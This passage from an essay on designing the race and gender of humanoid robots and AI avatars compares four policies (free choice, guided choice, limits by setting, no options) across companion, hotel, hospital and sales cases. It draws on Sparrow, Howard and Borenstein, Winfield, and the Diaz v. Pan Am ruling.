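Sparrow comes close to this policy in *Robotics has a race problem*, arguing that designers may need robots of different races in different places because race affects whom people trust. For example, a Black neighbourhood might see a White police robot as a provocation. In *The Ugly Truth About Ourselves and Our Robot Creations*, Howard and Borenstein (2017) want governing bodies that buy a police robot to demand proof that its makers consulted city residents. But neither paper makes the rules depend on whether users chose the machine.

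That would be a sensible dividing line, since hotel guests and hospital patients have to deal with a face that someone else may have picked to influence them. An insulting depiction also reaches more people in a hotel or hospital than on one person's phone.

Matching robots to places could itself become a kind of segregation. Sparrow warns against a world in which the teaching robots are all White, the shoeshine robots Black and the butlers Brown. Howard and Borenstein offer a partial answer in their test for treating groups differently, which says that the people responsible should admit they are doing it, give their evidence, and let those affected examine the reasons. A police force that did this could still make a bad decision, but residents would know about it and could object.

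### No options

Alan Winfield, a professor of robotics in Bristol, takes a position close to this policy on gender. In Robohub's *Should robots be gendered?* (2016), he doubts that it is moral to build robots that resemble men or women. He thinks sexualised robots would deepen the objectification of real women. He also argues that a humanlike body leads people to expect humanlike behaviour, which a robot "not much smarter than a washing machine" cannot deliver. That argument is weaker now that robots can hold a conversation, although the U1 still can't do the housework its body might suggest.

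Winfield's other argument is that giving a robot a gender deceives people, because robots have none. According to a 2020 reply, also published by Robohub, people attribute character to robots even when they understand exactly how the machines work. If so, someone can respond to a female voice without believing anything false. Winfield grants that gender cues affect people even when a robot is obviously a machine, so his complaint is more about influence than deception. Influence is most troubling when someone uses it against the person being influenced. His argument is therefore stronger against a sales avatar than against a companion whose user chose its voice.

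Howard would give robots neither a gender nor an ethnicity. Her interviewer objected that many White Americans see their own experience as neutral, so a supposedly neutral robot might turn out White. Howard replied that users will assign a gender or ethnicity anyway, based on what is comfortable for them, and that this is better than developers choosing. Her approach may work at home, where a woman might call her robot "she" because she prefers female company, but it is less convincing in public. People also do not always assign what they would find comfortable. In one experiment described earlier, participants rated a robot with no gender cue as more male than one designed to be male.

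Several experiments with real robots found no gender stereotyping, so Schiebinger (2019) goes too far in warning, in *The Robots are Coming! But Should They be Gendered?*, that stereotypes follow as soon as users assign a gender. Still, if users assign genders whatever the provider does, removing the option to choose a gender will not remove every stereotype.

The policy of offering no options also rules out lifelike machines. *Enactive Artificial Intelligence* notes that the more human the ABOT robots described earlier looked, the less neutral they seemed to raters. A provider that kept a realistic face and removed the menu would be choosing one race and one gender for everybody. UBTECH would therefore have to stop making the U1 to follow the policy in any meaningful sense.

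### Sparrow's dilemma

Sparrow thinks that makers of humanoid robots face a problem whatever colour they choose. He suspects that people see the usual white robots as White. If they do, people of other races do not see themselves represented, as when every character on television is White, and Sparrow thinks this undermines racial equality.

Sparrow sees a problem with the obvious remedy of making some robots look Black, Brown or Asian. Because robots exist to do what people tell them, he argues that a humanoid robot represents a person as a slave, and that representing Black or Brown people this way is especially objectionable given the history of slavery. He suggests that this representation might encourage users to treat real people as servants, or might be disrespectful even if nobody's behaviour changed, but he doesn't argue for either possibility at length.

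The second half of the dilemma, that a Black robot may remind people of a slave, is more serious for some machines than for others. A robot porter takes orders all day, while a robot tutor sets exercises and corrects pupils, so a Black robot tutor is much less likely to have this effect. A companion that can disagree with its user or refuse a request also seems less like a servant than one that agrees to everything. Providers can therefore reduce the problem by changing what a machine does as well as how it looks.

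Sparrow's own solution is to build robots that people do not see as having a race, either by making them blue or green or by making them look nothing like humans. There is some evidence that unusual colours help. He and colleagues found that neutrality, such as the view that a robot should not have a human skin tone, made up 2.5% of people's reasons for choosing the least humanlike robots and 10.6% for the most humanlike. Some people evidently used silver and teal to avoid race, particularly when the robot's shape made race harder to ignore. The researchers conclude that a very humanlike robot needs a clearly non-human finish to seem neutral.

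But nobody asked those participants whether the teal robots had a race. Sparrow worries that people might see any non-white robot in a service job as Black or Brown. He also points out that race can come from facial features, an accent or the job itself. Paint would not change any of these. A robot that talks must have some accent, and American students in an earlier experiment thought less of a computer tutor that sounded Spanish.

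Abandoning the human shape is more likely to work, because people do not assign races to household appliances. But it would mean giving up a humanoid robot's ability to communicate with gestures and fit into rooms designed for people. A hotel that only needs to check guests in would lose little by using a kiosk without a face, but such a machine would be a poor substitute for someone who wants a companion to look at while they talk.

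Even a successful raceless design would solve only part of the problem. It would stop favouring White people and would not cast anyone else as a servant, but it would represent no race, so people who wanted to see themselves represented still would not be. He and colleagues compare the wish for a neutral machine to colour-blind ideology, the attempt to end racism by ignoring race. The comparison is fair if a company uses silver robots to avoid thinking about how its machines treat customers of different races, but it seems harsh on someone who just wants a silver robot.

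### Is customer preference a good enough reason?

A hotel manager might defend a female receptionist robot by saying that guests prefer one. Pan Am made a similar argument after refusing to hire Celio Diaz as a flight attendant in 1967 because he was a man. The trial court accepted that passengers overwhelmingly preferred women, that women were better at reassuring anxious passengers, and that hiring men would lower the average standard of service because so few of them would do the job well.

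In *Diaz v. Pan American World Airways* (1971), the Fifth Circuit reversed a ruling that had let Pan Am hire only women as flight attendants. It held that the Civil Rights Act allows an employer to hire by sex only if the essence of the business would otherwise suffer, and that convenience is not enough. An airline's primary function is to transport people safely, which men could also do, and Pan Am already had 283 male stewards on some of its foreign flights. The court also refused to let passengers' preferences justify the policy, because it was largely "these very prejudices the Act was meant to overcome."

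A later case applied the same reasoning to Southwest Airlines, which had built its marketing around female staff and a "love" image. According to Lexplug's *Wilson v. Southwest Airlines Co*, the court called that image tangential to flying passengers safely. It said customer preference could matter where a company could not otherwise do its main job, as when an acting role requires authenticity.

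The most important difference between choosing a robot's gender and hiring by gender is that choosing a robot's gender doesn't deny anyone a job. The *Diaz* court thought that one of the law's main goals was to give men and women equal access to work, which a robot's appearance doesn't affect. It would therefore be excessive to make a hotel prove that its business depends on a female robot. A robot's appearance is partly decoration, and hotels already choose paintings and music to please their guests.

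But the court's doubt about preferences still applies. If guests prefer a female receptionist because they think women should do that job, their preference can't justify the choice, because it is part of the problem. The question about the primary function is also useful. Guests need a room key, and a neutral robot can presumably provide one as well as a female one. A museum avatar of Frederick Douglass, by contrast, should look like him because its function is to portray him.

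The hotel's case is even weaker than Pan Am's in one respect. Pan Am said it could not easily find men with a soothing manner. A robot maker can give its male, female and neutral models the same software, so a buyer who wants a soothing manner does not need to choose a robot by gender.

The analogy with employment law does not work for private companions. Employment law limits whom a company may turn away, but people can choose their friends and partners for any reason, including bad ones. An older man's choice of companion is much more like choosing a friend or partner than hiring staff.

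### Four cases

The table shows what each policy would mean for four machines, assuming that all of them avoid illegal content.

| Machine | Free choice | Guided choice | Limits by setting | No options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older person's companion | Any adult look | Any adult look, starting from neutral | Any adult look, if the user picks it | Non-human look |
| Hotel receptionist | Manager decides | Manager decides, starting from neutral | Neutral, unless the job requires otherwise | Non-human look |
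| Hospital intake avatar | Hospital decides | Hospital decides, starting from neutral | Patient decides | Non-human look or no face |
| Automatic sales avatar | Allowed | Allowed only if it does not recreate stereotyped pairings | Same face for everyone, or customer decides | Non-human look |

An 82-year-old woman in Birmingham who grew up in Jamaica might want a companion that looks and sounds like the women she knew there. Three of the policies would allow this. The no-options policy would not, although she is both the buyer and the user and nobody else need ever meet the character. For these reasons, a ban is harder on the user in this case than in any other, and does less to protect other people. A provider could offer her a non-human figure with a Jamaican voice, which might be familiar enough, but Howard would object to the voice as well.

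A son might buy an AI companion for his mother and pick a cheerful young blonde because he thinks she needs cheering up. Under limits that vary by setting, the provider would ask her to choose the look herself when she first switched it on.

The hotel cannot defend its choice of a robot's appearance by appealing to autonomy, and the experiments on compliance do not show that a particular gender would help guests check in. The hotel would therefore lose little by choosing a neutral look. A uniform, a local accent or a sense of humour could make a neutral robot more interesting without giving it an obvious gender, though the accent might suggest an ethnicity.

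The hospital avatar asks patients about their symptoms before they see a doctor. If matching the avatar's race to the patient's made patients more open, the no-options policy could harm their health. Until someone shows that matching has this effect, the hospital has no good reason to assign avatars by race, but it could let patients choose from several faces, including a non-human one.

Some patients would use that choice to avoid a Black avatar. Wigdor Law, an American law firm, gives the example of a patient who demands to be cared for only by White employees, and notes that customer preference is rarely a defence for an employer. Choosing an avatar doesn't take a shift away from a nurse or make a doctor listen to the demand. The hospital also cannot tell a prejudiced patient from one who wants someone familiar. It seems better to allow the choice in both cases than to question every patient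 about their motives, as long as the hospital does not offer the same choice of human staff.

The sales avatar is the hardest to defend. Free choice would permit it if the shop counts as the one choosing, but the argument from autonomy does not support it, because customers neither choose the face nor know why they are seeing it. A neutral default would not help, because software that maximises sales could soon replace the default face and rebuild the pairings that guided choice forbids, as in the earlier example of the online shop.

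When a shop shows each customer a different avatar, only the shop can see the pattern in its choices. It could argue that advertisers have always picked attractive faces, but a billboard shows everyone the same face, so critics can see it and complain. The shop could avoid the problem by showing everyone the same avatar or by letting customers pick.

All four policies exclude sexualised childlike characters and unauthorised copies of real people. All allow a neutral look, and none gives a provider a reason to serve some users worse than others. They disagree most about the private companion, where the no-options policy differs from the other three.

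### Which measures have researchers tested?

A provider that adopted guided choice or limits that vary by setting would still have to design its menus. Researchers have tested few of the tools it might use.

| Measure | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Neutral options on the menu | He and colleagues: chosen about half the time |
| Neutral look as the default | No direct test |
| Random order of options | No direct test |
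| Audits by group | One audit of persona prompts found stereotypes; no test of whether audits reduce them |
| User override | Tests of choosing a tutor at the start, with little or no benefit; no test of switching later |
| Refusing certain combinations | No direct test |
| Characters that object to abuse | Tested in three countries; made the robot more credible |

Neutral options cost little to add, and people clearly use them. He and colleagues also advise providers to question requests for "practical" colours, such as brown to hide dirt, because these may mask bias. It would be simpler to sell dark blue and charcoal robots as well, so that a builder worried only about dirt could buy one without being questioned.

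A neutral default might reduce the number of robots with a skin tone without changing how buyers sort them. In the earlier illustration, hospitals ordered 2,790 light robots and 430 dark ones. Suppose a neutral default persuaded half of the buyers of each to stay with silver:

light robots = 2,790 / 2 = 1,395

dark robots = 430 / 2 = 215

ratio = 1,395 / 215 ≈ 6.5

The hospitals would still have more than six light robots for every dark one. Random order would stop one skin tone from benefiting by always coming first, but it would not change what buyers think a hospital robot should look like. To change the ratio, a provider could send large customers a mixture of colours unless they asked for something else.

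Audits would at least reveal such patterns. Gendered Innovations' *Analyzing Gender and Intersectionality in Social Robots*, a Stanford guide, has designers ask whether a robot's features reinforce the segregation of men and women at work. That question is useful before launch, but the provider has to count sales afterwards to learn which robots ended up in which jobs.

Howard and Borenstein propose auditing how well a machine treats people, for example by comparing a medical robot's decisions and quality of care across patients' race and gender. Such audits need a lot of data. If an intake avatar misrecorded a symptom for 5% of one group and 8% of another, an audit would need more than 1,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A small clinic could not gather that much data, but a provider that supplied fifty clinics could.

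They also describe a test that needs no patients. The auditor changes only the race in the information given to the robot and checks whether it makes the same decision. A provider could likewise change only the avatar's race to see whether the software asks different questions when its character is Black.

Letting users override the default appearance works best on a screen, where a hotel guest can change the face with one tap. A robot with a moulded head would need a second head or a kiosk beside it. In a lobby, other people might also see a guest reject a receptionist designed to look Black. The hotel could reduce that problem by offering a single non-human alternative instead of a full menu, and by resetting the screen after each guest.

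Refusing combinations of traits is easy when users choose from a list but difficult when they type a description, because they can reword it. A rule against Filipina nurse characters would also block users it isn't meant to stop, such as a Filipina nurse who wants a companion with her own job and background. A provider could avoid this by letting her create the character while declining to advertise "Filipina nurse" as a ready-made product.
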